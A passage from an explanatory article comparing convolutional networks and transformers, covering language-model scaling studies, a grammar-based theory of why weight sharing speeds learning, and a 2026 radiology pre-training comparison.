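|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 / 17 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 2.47 / 2.50 | 69.3 / 51.1 | 56.9 / 51.3 | 73.6 / 49.5 |
| Small | 60 / 67 | 3.7 / 3.8 | 2.02 / 2.10 | 78.1 / 71.8 | 65.3 / 59.9 | 81.9 / 64.7 |
| Base | 223 / 210 | 11.4 / 10.6 | 1.75 / 1.95 | 83.8 / 73.8 | 74.0 / 63.6 | 86.3 / 70.3 |
| Large | 738 / 741 | 34.3 / 41.0 | 1.61 / 1.76 | 86.4 / 76.8 | 78.3 / 65.6 | 88.6 / 76.3 |
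| XL | 2,900 / 2,300 | 63.8 / 77.0 | 1.49 / 1.75 | 87.8 / 73.3 | 81.5 / 64.1 | 89.5 / 72.9 |

The transformer leads in pre-training at every size, and its lead grows from 0.03 to 0.26. Going from Large to XL nearly doubled the convolutional network's compute but lowered its loss by only 0.01, and its scores on all three task collections fell.

At the smallest size, the convolutional network was already 18 points behind on GLUE and 24 points behind on SQuAD. SuperGLUE was the only later task where the gap grew fairly steadily, from about 5 points at the two smallest sizes to 17 at the largest.

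The XL convolutional network reached the same pre-training loss as the Base transformer, 1.75, with ten times as many parameters and nearly seven times the compute. Yet the transformer scored about 10 points higher on GLUE and SuperGLUE and 13 points higher on SQuAD. Much of the difference on those tasks must therefore come from something other than how well the models predict words.

A few other designs did change rank relative to the transformer as the models grew. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search assembled from attention and convolution, had about the same loss as the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) and a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). This reversal is weaker evidence than the steadily widening gap for lightweight convolution, because the difference at the smallest size is tiny and the paper doesn't report run-to-run variation.

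### The fitted slopes

For each design, Tay and colleagues fitted one straight line relating pre-training quality to compute and another relating accuracy on the later tasks to compute. They summarised the design by the slopes of these lines. A higher slope means that extra compute improves the network more.

| Design | Difference from the standard transformer | Slope, pre-training | Slope, later tasks |
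|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer | Applies the same layers repeatedly | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| GLU-Transformer | Gated feed-forward networks | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Funnel Transformer | Shortens the sequence inside the encoder | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Evolved Transformer | Mixes attention and convolution | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| MoS-Transformer | Combines several softmaxes at the output | 0.43 | 0.21 |
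| Lightweight convolution | Convolution instead of self-attention | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | Fixed learned mixing of positions in the encoder | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer | Approximate attention, linear in text length | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Switch Transformer | Sends each token to one of many feed-forward networks | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| ALBERT | Shares one set of weights across layers | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The standard transformer has the highest slope both in pre-training and on the later tasks. Designs that keep ordinary attention mostly come close to it, while those that replace or approximate attention gain much less from extra compute. The Switch Transformer accounts for the 40 billion parameters at the top of the size range, but Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled its largest version badly.

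The MoS-Transformer had a lower loss than the standard transformer at all five sizes, despite its lower slope. Its lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.04 as the networks grew, and at the largest size it needed 1.75 times as much compute to keep that lead.

The slopes are also not scaling exponents as defined earlier. They come from fitting straight lines with no loss floor, and the points do not lie on a straight line. The transformer's loss fell by 0.45 from Tiny to Small but by only 0.12 from Large to XL. Part of that flattening occurred because the number of training steps was fixed, so the largest networks trained on no more text than the smallest. Researchers who want the most from a compute budget increase network size and data together, and the designs could rank differently if trained that way.

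The paper does not give the scale of the axes, but the first table allows a rough check of the slopes. A line fitted to the transformer's five points, with compute on a logarithmic axis, has a slope of 0.54, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.54. The same fit for lightweight convolution gives 0.40 instead of the published 0.32, perhaps because the published slope includes networks with other settings. Without the XL networks, the slopes are 0.59 and 0.47. The transformer's slope is steeper in every case, but the size of the difference depends on which networks the fit includes. *(Mis)Fitting* surveys more than 50 scaling studies and concludes that most also leave out details needed to reproduce them.

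The shared training recipe, taken from T5, may also have hurt the convolutional networks. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) had already found that dynamic convolution did badly in translation when it used shared settings without tuning. In the ten-architecture comparison, dynamic convolution scored worse than lightweight convolution on all three task collections at each of its four sizes, except for a tie on GLUE at the smallest size.

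### A more favourable result in 2021

A year earlier, an overlapping group of researchers had reached a more positive conclusion about convolutional networks. *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) compared T5 with three convolutional networks at one size, about 230 million parameters, using the same pre-training text and number of steps as the later study. The convolutional networks replaced self-attention with lightweight, dynamic or dilated convolutions, but their decoders kept attention to the encoder.

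| Task | Test examples | Transformer | Lightweight convolution | Best of the three convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 205,781 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| Toxic comments (Wikipedia) | 234,564 | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 25,000 | 94.2% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1,800 | 92.1% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | 359 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
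| Types of question (TREC) | 500 | 93.6% | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 7,600 | 93.5% | 93.6% | 93.9% |

At least one convolutional network beat the transformer on six of the seven tasks, but mostly by very small margins. The 1.2-point lead on tweets is a difference of four tweets, and the 0.6-point lead on question types is a difference of three questions. The comparison also favours convolution because it sets the best of three networks against a single transformer. Lightweight convolution alone beat the transformer on four tasks, tied on two and lost on one, and its lead exceeded half a point only on Wikipedia comments. On an eighth task, translating sentences into logical formulas, the transformer scored 77.5% on unfamiliar combinations of words and convolution scored 76.9%.

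The experiment supports the paper's main argument, that pre-training and architecture are separate advances. Pre-training raised accuracy on SST-2 from 78% to 92% for the transformer and from 82% to 92% for lightweight convolution. Researchers had mostly pre-trained transformers, so it was easy to credit the architecture with gains that came from pre-training.

The two studies are consistent, because the tasks in the table each involve a single text, while many tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE involve two. When Tay and colleagues tested pairs of texts in 2021, their convolutional networks did much worse than the transformer. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another, convolution reached about 75% and the transformer about 84%. On SQuAD, the scores were about 70 and 90. These gaps are similar to those at Base size in 2022, when lightweight convolution trailed by 10 points on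 GLUE and 16 on SQuAD.

### Comparing two texts

Tay and colleagues attribute the weakness to the form of these tasks, in which both texts go into the encoder as one sequence. Self-attention can compare any word of one text directly with any word of the other, but convolution cannot. One way to test this explanation is to add some attention to a convolutional network. In the 2021 experiments, adding one layer of attention between the texts raised the convolutional network's MultiNLI accuracy from about 75% to about 83%, within a point of the transformer's.

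Limited reach is only part of the problem. With 12 layers and a kernel of 7 tokens, each output of the 2021 encoder depends on at most 73 tokens, too few to connect a question with an answer far into a long passage. But most MultiNLI pairs fit inside that window, and convolution still lost nine points on that task. The decoder kept its attention to the encoder, so it could also combine information from the two texts, but that evidently was not enough.

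*Pay Attention to MLPs* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced gMLP, a network whose filters span the whole input but do not depend on the words in it. The filters use the same weights at every position, so each one is in effect a very wide convolution. The layer multiplies the filter's output by another part of each token's vector, a form of gating. The researchers compared gMLP with a transformer encoder on predicting masked words (measured by perplexity, where lower is better), on SST-2, which has single sentences, and on MultiNLI. The transformer's figure comes first.

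| Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | SST-2 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 / 59 | 4.91 / 5.25 | 90.4% / 91.2% | 81.5% / 77.7% |
| 110 / 102 | 4.26 / 4.35 | 91.3% / 92.3% | 83.3% / 80.9% |
| 195 / 187 | 3.83 / 3.79 | 92.1% / 93.5% | 85.2% / 82.8% |
| 365 / 357 | 3.47 / 3.43 | 92.8% / 95.1% | 86.3% / 84.6% |

As the networks grew, gMLP overtook the transformer in pre-training, the opposite of what happened to lightweight convolution. It did better than the transformer on single sentences at every size and worse on sentence pairs, though the gap on pairs shrank from 3.8 to 1.7 points. Adding a single attention head of width 64 was enough to close that gap. These results support the explanation for the later tasks, but they count against the idea that fixed weights alone prevent a network from scaling in pre-training. Removing gMLP's gating worsened its perplexity from 4.35 to 5.14. The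 comparison matches parameters instead of compute, and in a later run at about 350 million parameters gMLP used about a quarter more operations than the transformer.

Attention may not be necessary even for tasks on pairs of texts. In *Pretraining Without Attention*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2022) trained BiGS, a network of gated recurrent layers that never compare pairs of tokens. BiGS matched BERT, a transformer encoder from 2018, on GLUE, a benchmark that includes the text-pair task MultiNLI.

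The explanation also does not account for the pre-training gap. Filling in missing words does not require comparing two separate texts, yet lightweight convolution fell further behind on that task as well. Its narrow kernels are a plausible cause if the 2022 networks kept the 7-token kernel from 2021, since wider kernels had scored better in Wu and colleagues' translation experiments.

### Later comparisons

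Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-architecture study with convolutional networks at today's sizes. The nearest successor, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), covers only variants of the transformer. Zhao, Lu and colleagues trained a standard transformer and 19 variants, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 23 billion tokens. They repeated three of these runs with different random seeds to measure random variation. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that two variants beat the standard transformer on 12 downstream tasks. One of the two failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

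The results support the warning that pre-training loss can be misleading. Replacing the softmax in attention with a function that scores each token separately raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy on later tasks by 16 points.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence that architecture can change the scaling exponent. It compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Removing most of the transformer's refinements since 2017 barely changed its exponent, which fits the 2022 pattern that replacing attention mattered much more than adjusting the rest. However, the largest network had only 29 million parameters, and the exponents depend on an assumed loss floor of 1.9.

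The claim that the standard transformer scales best has held up less well. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, improved the scaling exponent by making transformers grow during training. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that an updated LSTM outperforms a transformer at equal compute, and suggests that this is because the same compute can train a larger network. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, trained over 500 language models and found that hybrids scaled better than a transformer, a recurrent network, or Hyena, a purely convolutional network.

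Newer designs that replace attention have trouble finding a particular item in their input. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers and recurrent networks with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. In one 8-billion-parameter pair, the recurrent network scored 67.9 on a set of 13 standard benchmarks and the transformer 67.1. Allen-Zhu then gave both models five sentences stating people's birth years, scattered through 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. The transformer answered correctly 98.2% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%. The recurrent network has ample memory for five names and years, but it has to learn to store them before the question appears, while a transformer keeps every token and can refer back to any of them.

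## An artificial grammar on which convolution learns faster

On real text, convolutional networks gained less from extra compute than the transformer did. But in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) found that on an artificial language, a convolutional network's loss fell faster than a transformer's as training data increased. Because the rules of the language are known exactly, the researchers could calculate how much data each design needs. In their theory, weight sharing explains the difference.

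### The Random Hierarchy Model

The language comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, which *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced as a simple model of data built from parts, the way sentences are built from phrases and phrases from words. It is a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with several others, regardless of the surrounding symbols.

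Each sentence starts as a single hidden symbol, the root. A rule replaces the root with *s* symbols from the level below, further rules replace each of those with *s* more, and after *L* levels there are $s^L$ visible tokens. These replacements form a tree, and the network receives only the tokens at the bottom.

Every level has a vocabulary of *v* symbols, and every hidden symbol has *m* equally likely rules. The researchers choose the rules at random once and then keep them fixed. Two different symbols never produce the same group, so a group of *s* tokens always identifies its parent. With *s* = 2, the hidden symbol A might become "ab" or "ca", while B becomes "bb" or "ac". The groups "ab" and "ca" are then synonyms, because exchanging one for the other does not affect the rest of the sentence.

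The grammar allows *mv* of the $v^s$ possible groups, a fraction

$$f = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}}$$

If *f* were 1, every sequence would be a valid sentence, so the tokens would carry no information about one another and there would be nothing to learn.

The network's task is to predict the last token of a sentence from all the others. In one case that Cagnetta and colleagues studied, *v* = 16, *m* = 4 and *s* = 2, so the grammar allows 64 of the 256 possible pairs and *f* is 0.25. With four levels of rules, a sentence has 16 tokens. Producing it takes one choice of root and 15 choices of rule, so there are 16 × 4¹⁵ possible sentences, about 17 billion. A program that counted which token followed each sequence would need billions of examples, far more than a network that recovers the hidden symbols.

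### Finding hidden symbols through correlations

A network can detect the hidden symbols because synonyms have the same statistical relation to the rest of the sentence. If "ab" and "ca" both come from A, they give the same information about the last token, so the network can group them together, which amounts to recovering A. It can then move one level up and group pairs of hidden symbols by their relation to the last token.

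This only works if the training set is large enough to show the relation. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) calculated how much data a transformer needs for this. They used the correlation between two tokens, meaning how much more or less often they occur together than by chance. Correlations weaken with distance in the tree because each random choice of rule between two tokens makes them less dependent on each other.

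Let *l* be the depth of a hidden symbol, counted upwards from the tokens. To recover the symbols at depth *l*, a network needs the correlation between the last token and tokens whose nearest common ancestor with it lies *l* + 1 levels up. The typical size of that correlation is

$$C_l = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3\, m^{2l+1}}}$$

In a training set of *P* sentences, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about $1/\sqrt{v^2 P}$. The real correlation stands out once it exceeds this noise. Setting the two equal gives the number of sentences that the transformer needs:

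$$P_l = \frac{v\, m^{2l+1}}{1-f}$$

The numerator counts the choices that separate the two ends of the connection. There are *v* possible common ancestors, each with *m* rules for splitting it. Below the ancestor, one branch leads to the last token and the other to the distant tokens, and each branch has *l* further rules with *m* options each.

### What weight sharing changes

A convolutional network can shorten one of those branches. It learns the depth-1 rules from the tokens closest to the last one, where the correlations are strongest. Because it applies the same filters at every position, it then recovers the depth-1 symbols throughout the sentence. To learn the next level, it can compare the last token with distant hidden symbols instead of distant tokens. Those symbols correlate more strongly with the last token because fewer random choices separate them from it.

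The same happens at each level. However deep the network has got, the distant branch contributes only one rule, while the branch that leads to the last token still contributes *l*. The count becomes *v* × *m* × *m*ˡ × *m*, so the convolutional network needs

$$P_l = \frac{v\, m^{l+2}}{1-f}$$

Attention layers also share weights, but the transformers in the 2024 experiments used absolute position vectors, so they lacked translation equivariance. According to this theory, a transformer has to detect each distant correlation among the tokens themselves.

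For *v* = 16, *m* = 4 and *s* = 2, the formulas give the following numbers. The last column follows from Cagnetta and Wyart's calculation of the average number of last tokens still possible once a network has recovered the symbols up to that depth.

| Depth recovered | Earlier tokens in use | Sentences needed, transformer | Sentences needed, convolutional network | Possible last tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
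| 1 | 3 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 22,000 | 5,500 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 15 | 350,000 | 22,000 | 1.3 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so the ratios between the numbers are more meaningful than the numbers. At depth 1 the two designs need the same amount of data, because the convolutional network has no hidden symbols to reuse. The transformer needs 4 times as much data as the convolutional network at depth 2, and 16 times as much at depth 3.

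### The two exponents

The scaling exponents follow from comparing the resources each extra level requires with how much it lowers the loss. A wrong candidate for the last token remains possible only if it fits an allowed group, which happens with probability of about *f* at each level. Each extra level therefore multiplies the excess loss by about *f*. The loss floor is above zero because, even in a tree with unlimited levels, about 1.2 candidates for the last token would remain possible on average, compared with 1.3 for the four-level sentences in the table.

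Each extra level also multiplies the data needed by *m*² for the transformer and by *m* for the convolutional network. The excess loss then follows a power of the training set size *P*:

$$\text{transformer: } P^{\,\log f/(2\log m)} \qquad\qquad \text{convolutional network: } P^{\,\log f/\log m}$$

With *f* = 0.25 and *m* = 4, the exponents are −0.5 and −1, so ten times the data cuts the transformer's excess loss by a factor of about 3.2 and the convolutional network's by a factor of 10. The convolutional exponent is twice the transformer's for any *v*, *m* and *s*, so the convolutional network's lead grows with the size of the training set. The comparisons on images never established a difference in exponent in favor of either design.

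The loss falls in steps, one each time the network recovers another level, and the power law is a smooth approximation of those steps. The power law describes only the later ones. By Cagnetta and Wyart's formula, the first two steps in this example cut the excess loss by factors of 1.9 and 2.6, and later cuts approach a factor of 4.

### Tests of the explanation

Cagnetta and Wyart had already found in 2024 that, on a grammar with *v* = 64 and *m* = 8, a convolutional network reached the third step of the staircase with noticeably less data than a transformer. They suspected weight sharing was the cause, but the later steps required too much data for them to investigate this systematically.

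They also took convolutional networks trained on the grammar with *v* = 16 and *m* = 4, replaced groups of tokens with synonyms, and measured how much the networks' internal vectors changed. As the training set grew, these replacements stopped changing the vectors in the deeper layers, first for the lowest level of hidden symbols and then for higher ones. This supports the idea that the networks recover the hidden symbols.

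The theory also implies that local connections alone would not make a network learn faster. If the network had separate weights at each position, it could not apply what it learned near the last token to the rest of the sentence, so it would need about as much data as the transformer.

Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, derived the same faster scaling for a different task. They trained a convolutional diffusion model, which learns to generate data by removing noise step by step, to generate whole sentences of the grammar. Its sentences obeyed the low-level rules first and the higher-level ones only after training on more data, in line with the convolutional formula. Their most careful measurement, which varied *m*, is less informative about the difference between the designs because it used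 a two-level grammar, for which the convolutional and transformer formulas both give *m*³.

These derivations assume that a network trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, learns as soon as the correlations stand out from the noise. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved something close to this for the task of naming the root symbol. They showed that the number of examples a deep convolutional network needs, when trained one layer at a time, grows roughly as $m^L$. Researchers conjecture that shallow networks need about $m^{s^L}$. For *m* = 4, *s* = 2 and *L* = 4, these are 256 and 4.3 billion, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers only convolutional networks, so it does not show that transformers need more data.

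### How the grammar differs from real language

Cagnetta and colleagues built the convolutional network to fit the grammar. Its kernel covers *s* positions and moves *s* positions at a time, so at each step it covers exactly the group that one rule produced. The network has one layer for each level of the grammar. Nobody could tailor a network to English this way, because phrases vary in length and sentences vary in structure.

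In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) relaxed this assumption. In their grammar, a rule can produce either two or three symbols, so the tree's shape varies between sentences and a network has to work out where each group begins and ends. They trained a convolutional network with overlapping kernels, a transformer, and a special network whose filters follow the steps of a parsing algorithm. The amount of data each network needed grew in proportion to *v*², the square of the vocabulary size. With three levels of rules, the special network needed by far the least data and the transformer the most, with the convolutional network in between.

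Convolution therefore still had an advantage, but it was a constant factor instead of a better exponent. The task had also changed from predicting the last token to naming the root symbol, so the varying trees may not be why the difference in exponents disappeared.

The transformer in the 2025 study was also simpler than those used in practice because it had no feed-forward networks. In translation, these networks accounted for much of the transformer's lead over earlier convolutional designs. They seem to matter less on this grammar, since Cagnetta and Wyart found in 2024 that removing them, along with residual connections and normalisation, did not affect a transformer's performance.

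The task also matters, because the networks here learned only from the last token of each sentence, whereas a language model learns from predicting every token in a text. Predicting every token trains a transformer on the same rules at many positions, which may give it some of the benefit that convolution gets from sharing weights.

The argument about correlations also applies to transformers trained on real text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how fast correlations between tokens weaken with distance (exponent β) and how fast longer contexts make the next token more predictable (exponent γ). Using the same comparison of signal with noise, they derived a scaling exponent of α = γ/(2β), in the sign convention used earlier. This gives 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by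 AI, and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. The transformers they trained on each collection had scaling exponents that agreed with these values, though the test covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens.

At α = 0.185, ten times the data removes about 35% of the excess loss, far less than in the artificial grammar. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues credit the convolutional advantage to translation equivariance, but caution that it "may not hold" for real text. They suggest that many deep designs, perhaps including convolutional networks, may share the same exponents on a given text and differ only in the constant factor, but they did not test convolutional networks.

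*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) trained tree-shaped networks on real text. These networks, called tree-grams, merge neighbouring tokens level by level until a single vector remains. The paper compared them with transformers that had the same number of parameters and training steps. On TinyStories, tree-grams predicted the next token better than shallow transformers when the context was short, but fell behind deeper transformers beyond about eight tokens. This suggests that a tree captures the structure of short stretches of text fairly well. The result does not test weight sharing, because tree-grams, unlike convolutional networks, use different merging weights at different positions. Das and colleagues note that better training methods for tree-grams might narrow the gap at longer contexts.

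## Radiology in 2026: both designs pre-trained on the same scans

Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, pre-trained a convolutional network and a transformer on the same 2.1 million medical scans and tested them on a wide range of tasks. Both designs could also learn from identical data on the artificial grammar, because the researchers generated it, but comparisons on real data have rarely been so closely matched. The largest test on photographs compared a convolutional network with transformers that other teams had trained.

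The scans come from 125 hospital, research and public sources. About 72% are MRI, 27% CT and 2% PET, all of which produce three-dimensional images made of small cells called voxels. Of the 108 test tasks, 58 make up the main evaluation: outlining organs or lesions (34 datasets), detecting lesions (9), classifying scans (8), retrieving similar scans (5) and writing reports (2). The others cover model development, microscope images, scans from unfamiliar hospitals, and trials by outside partners.

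### The two networks

The convolutional model is the encoder of a U-Net, a design from 2015 that became the standard for outlining structures in medical images. A U-Net shrinks the image over several stages, then enlarges it again until it can label every voxel. Shrinking lets the deeper layers cover large regions and capture what they contain, but it loses the exact edges. Shortcut connections therefore copy the output of each shrinking stage to the enlarging stage of the same size.

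Scans differ far more in shape than photographs do, and their voxels are often much longer in one direction than in the others. The program nnU-Net sets up a U-Net for each dataset, choosing the input size, kernel shapes and number of stages to suit the scans. Harsy and colleagues used one of its larger layouts.

The transformer cuts a block of 192 × 192 × 192 voxels into cubes 8 voxels wide, which gives 13,824 tokens, about 70 times as many as a Vision Transformer usually gets from a photograph. For this many tokens, and with a feed-forward network of the usual size, the formulas given earlier imply that attention's scores and averages take about twice as much arithmetic as the rest of the layer.

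### Masked autoencoding

Both final models learned by masked autoencoding, the self-supervised method mentioned earlier in which a network fills in hidden parts of an image. A typical loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and the true values of the hidden voxels:

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{v \in M} \left(\hat{x}_v - x_v\right)^2$$

Here *M* is the set of hidden voxels, $x_v$ is a voxel's true value and $\hat{x}_v$ is the network's prediction. To fill in half a kidney, the network has to learn what kidneys usually look like. The researchers then keep the encoder, discard the part that reconstructs the scan, and fine-tune it on a labelled task.

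A transformer can skip the hidden tokens, so with 80% of the cubes hidden, its encoder processes only about 2,765 tokens. A convolutional network slides its kernels over the whole grid, including the hidden cubes. Harsy and colleagues tried an adaptation from earlier work that makes convolution account for the hidden cubes, but it brought no consistent improvement.

The researchers chose masked autoencoding after trials on 630,000 public scans. Separate teams tuned three methods, using about 25,000 GPU-hours each. The methods were masked autoencoding, DINOv2 (a predecessor of DINOv3), and contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two crops of the same scan and different vectors to crops of different scans. Masked autoencoding gave the best overall results on nine development tasks. The convolutional network was better at outlining and detection, and the transformer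 was better at classification.

### Making the networks larger

The researchers then trained each design at two sizes. The convolutional networks had 102 million and 696 million parameters, and the transformers had 205 million and 674 million. On the development tasks, the larger transformer did substantially better than the smaller one. The larger convolutional network beat the smaller one only on the two detection tasks, where scores varied a good deal. It also took much more computation to fine-tune. The researchers therefore chose the small convolutional network and the large transformer as the final pair.

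This differs from the result on photographs, where convolutional networks improved steadily with size and compute. Two sizes per design are too few to fit a scaling exponent, and the final models also differ in much more than their layers:

| | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 102 million | 674 million |
| Blocks per training step | 8 | 96 |
| Pre-training compute (GPU-hours) | About 500 | About 12,500 |
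| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW |
| Hidden part of each block | 75%, in cubes of 16 voxels | 80%, in cubes of 8 voxels |

In 625,000 steps, the transformer processed 60 million blocks, about 28 per scan. If the convolutional network ran for the same number of steps, it processed 5 million blocks, or between two and three per scan.

The convolutional network got less compute, but Harsy and colleagues did try to improve it. Larger batches didn't help, and varying its depth, width, learning rate, masking pattern and loss function gave no consistent gain. The transformer improved with more layers and longer training. Masked autoencoding probably stops helping this kind of convolutional network early, whatever its size. A larger one might do better with a different training method, but the researchers scaled up only masked autoencoding. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of model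 size and data size, which would have required many more training runs.

### Outlining organs and lesions

Researchers score an outline by the Dice coefficient, which measures how far the network's outline *A* overlaps an expert's outline *B*:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the expert marks 100 voxels and the network marks 120, with 90 in common, the Dice score is 180/220, or 0.82. The same boundary error lowers the score more for small structures than for large ones. Shifting a cube 40 voxels wide by one voxel lowers its score from 1 to 0.975, while the same shift lowers the score of a cube 4 voxels wide to 0.75.

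The next table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, with and without pre-training. The measures for classification, retrieval and reports are explained below.

| Task | Convolutional, no pre-training | Convolutional, pre-trained | Transformer, no pre-training | Transformer, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining, 34 datasets (Dice) | 70.4 | 71.5 | 58.5 | 67.4 |
| Classification, 8 datasets (AUROC) | 72.9 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 74.8 |
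| Retrieval, 5 datasets (average precision) | Not tested | 80.2 | Not tested | 92.1 |
| Reports, 1 dataset (F1 for abnormalities) | Not tested | 14.6 | Not tested | 43.7 |

The pre-trained convolutional network beat the default nnU-Net, which trains from scratch on each dataset, by 1.9 points. About 0.8 points came from the larger network layout and the rest from pre-training. That is a small gain for 2.1 million scans, but none of the seven earlier pre-trained models in the comparison beat nnU-Net. Pre-training helped more when labels were scarce, raising the average score on six datasets from 50.3 to 53.3 with ten labelled scans per dataset.

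Pre-training raised the transformer's score by 8.9 points, but it still scored lower than a convolutional network that had no pre-training. The two pre-trained models differed by 4.1 points (95% interval 3.4 to 4.8).

Some of that gap comes from a technique Harsy and colleagues designed for the convolutional network. Before fine-tuning, they reshape the pre-trained network into the layout that nnU-Net recommends for the dataset. For scans with thick slices, for example, they average a 3 × 3 × 3 kernel along one axis to get a 1 × 3 × 3 kernel. With a fixed layout, the convolutional network scored 70.3, reducing its lead over the transformer to 2.9 points.

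The reshaping matters most for scans with unusual proportions. On a pancreas dataset with very uneven voxels, the fixed pre-trained network scored 61.8, a reshaped network without pre-training scored 63.7, and a reshaped pre-trained network scored 67.0. On a lung tumour dataset, however, reshaping lowered the score from 70.3 to 66.2.

### Classification, retrieval and reports

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen scan with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. If four scans show a tumour and five do not, there are 20 ways to pair a scan that shows one with a scan that does not, and a network that ranks 15 of those pairs correctly has an AUROC of 0.75.

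The pre-trained transformer had the best average rank over the eight classification datasets, but its lead is uncertain. Its AUROC was 74.8, about the same as the 74.9 scored by CT-FM, an earlier convolutional network pre-trained by contrastive learning. The intervals for the difference in rank between the transformer and three other models, including CT-FM, contain zero. The order also varied by dataset. CT-FM scored 91.7 at finding bleeding in head scans, compared with 82.5 for the transformer, but the transformer was better at finding aneurysms, scoring 74.3 to CT-FM's 69.6.

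In the retrieval test, a network has to find scans that match a given one, for instance in whether they show a tumour. Average precision is high when the matching scans come near the top of the list. The researchers used the networks without fine-tuning them. The transformer ranked first or second on every dataset, but Merlin, a model pre-trained on abdominal CT scans paired with their reports, was about as good. Merlin's average precision at recognising tumours was slightly higher, 93.4 against 92.1, but again the difference is within the uncertainty.

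Harsy and colleagues connected each frozen network to a language model with 3 billion parameters and trained the language model to write reports from the network's output. On chest scans, they checked which abnormalities the reports mentioned. The F1 score, which balances missed abnormalities against false ones, was 43.7 for nnFoundation's transformer, 14.6 for its convolutional network, and 42.8 for CURIA, an earlier transformer that processes a scan slice by slice. The transformer's lead over CURIA is also within the uncertainty, but its lead over the convolutional network is far larger than the uncertainty.

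### Local detail or training method

Harsy and colleagues attribute the split to the designs themselves. They say convolution's bias towards nearby voxels helps it place edges precisely, while attention is better at combining evidence from the whole scan. They add that large-scale pre-training increases these differences.

The runs without pre-training only partly support this. Pre-training narrowed the convolutional network's lead at outlining from 11.9 points to 4.1. But in classification, the convolutional network led by 6.4 points without pre-training, which is hard to explain if convolution is poor at judging a scan as a whole. The transformer overtook it only after masked autoencoding.

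Masked autoencoding may suit transformers better. It raised the transformer's classification score by 8.3 points and lowered the convolutional network's by 4.8. Harsy and colleagues suspect that learning to reconstruct voxels prepares convolutional networks poorly for classifying scans. CT-FM supports this suspicion, since it is a convolutional network and tied with the transformer after contrastive learning on 148,000 CT scans, about a fourteenth as many as the transformer used. Harsy's team also tried contrastive learning with a convolutional network in early trials, but reused the settings tuned for the transformer.

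Report writing gives the best evidence that attention has an advantage. Changing the pre-training method helped convolution, with CT-FM scoring 27.6 against 14.6 for nnFoundation's convolutional network, but both transformers scored over 40. CURIA was pre-trained with DINOv2, so masked autoencoding can't explain its result. The test may still favour transformers, because the language model was originally built to work with a transformer image encoder. Attention alone did not guarantee a good score, since SwinUNETR, whose encoder is a Swin transformer, scored only 2.2.

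The convolutional network's lead in outlining is the best supported of these results, because it appeared with and without pre-training. Convolution may not be the only reason for the lead, since the transformer's first step merges each cube of 512 voxels into one token, while a U-Net keeps a full-resolution copy of its early output. However, the transformer reconstructed hidden bone edges and brain folds more sharply than the convolutional network did, so the merging doesn't remove all fine detail.

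For a hospital that needs outlines, the convolutional network also takes less compute to train. Its pre-training used a twenty-fifth of the transformer's compute, and it kept about 99% of its final score when the team cut fine-tuning to 15% of the usual length. Some of the outside partners could not run the large transformer on their hardware, so all the partners received the small one.

### Software in use

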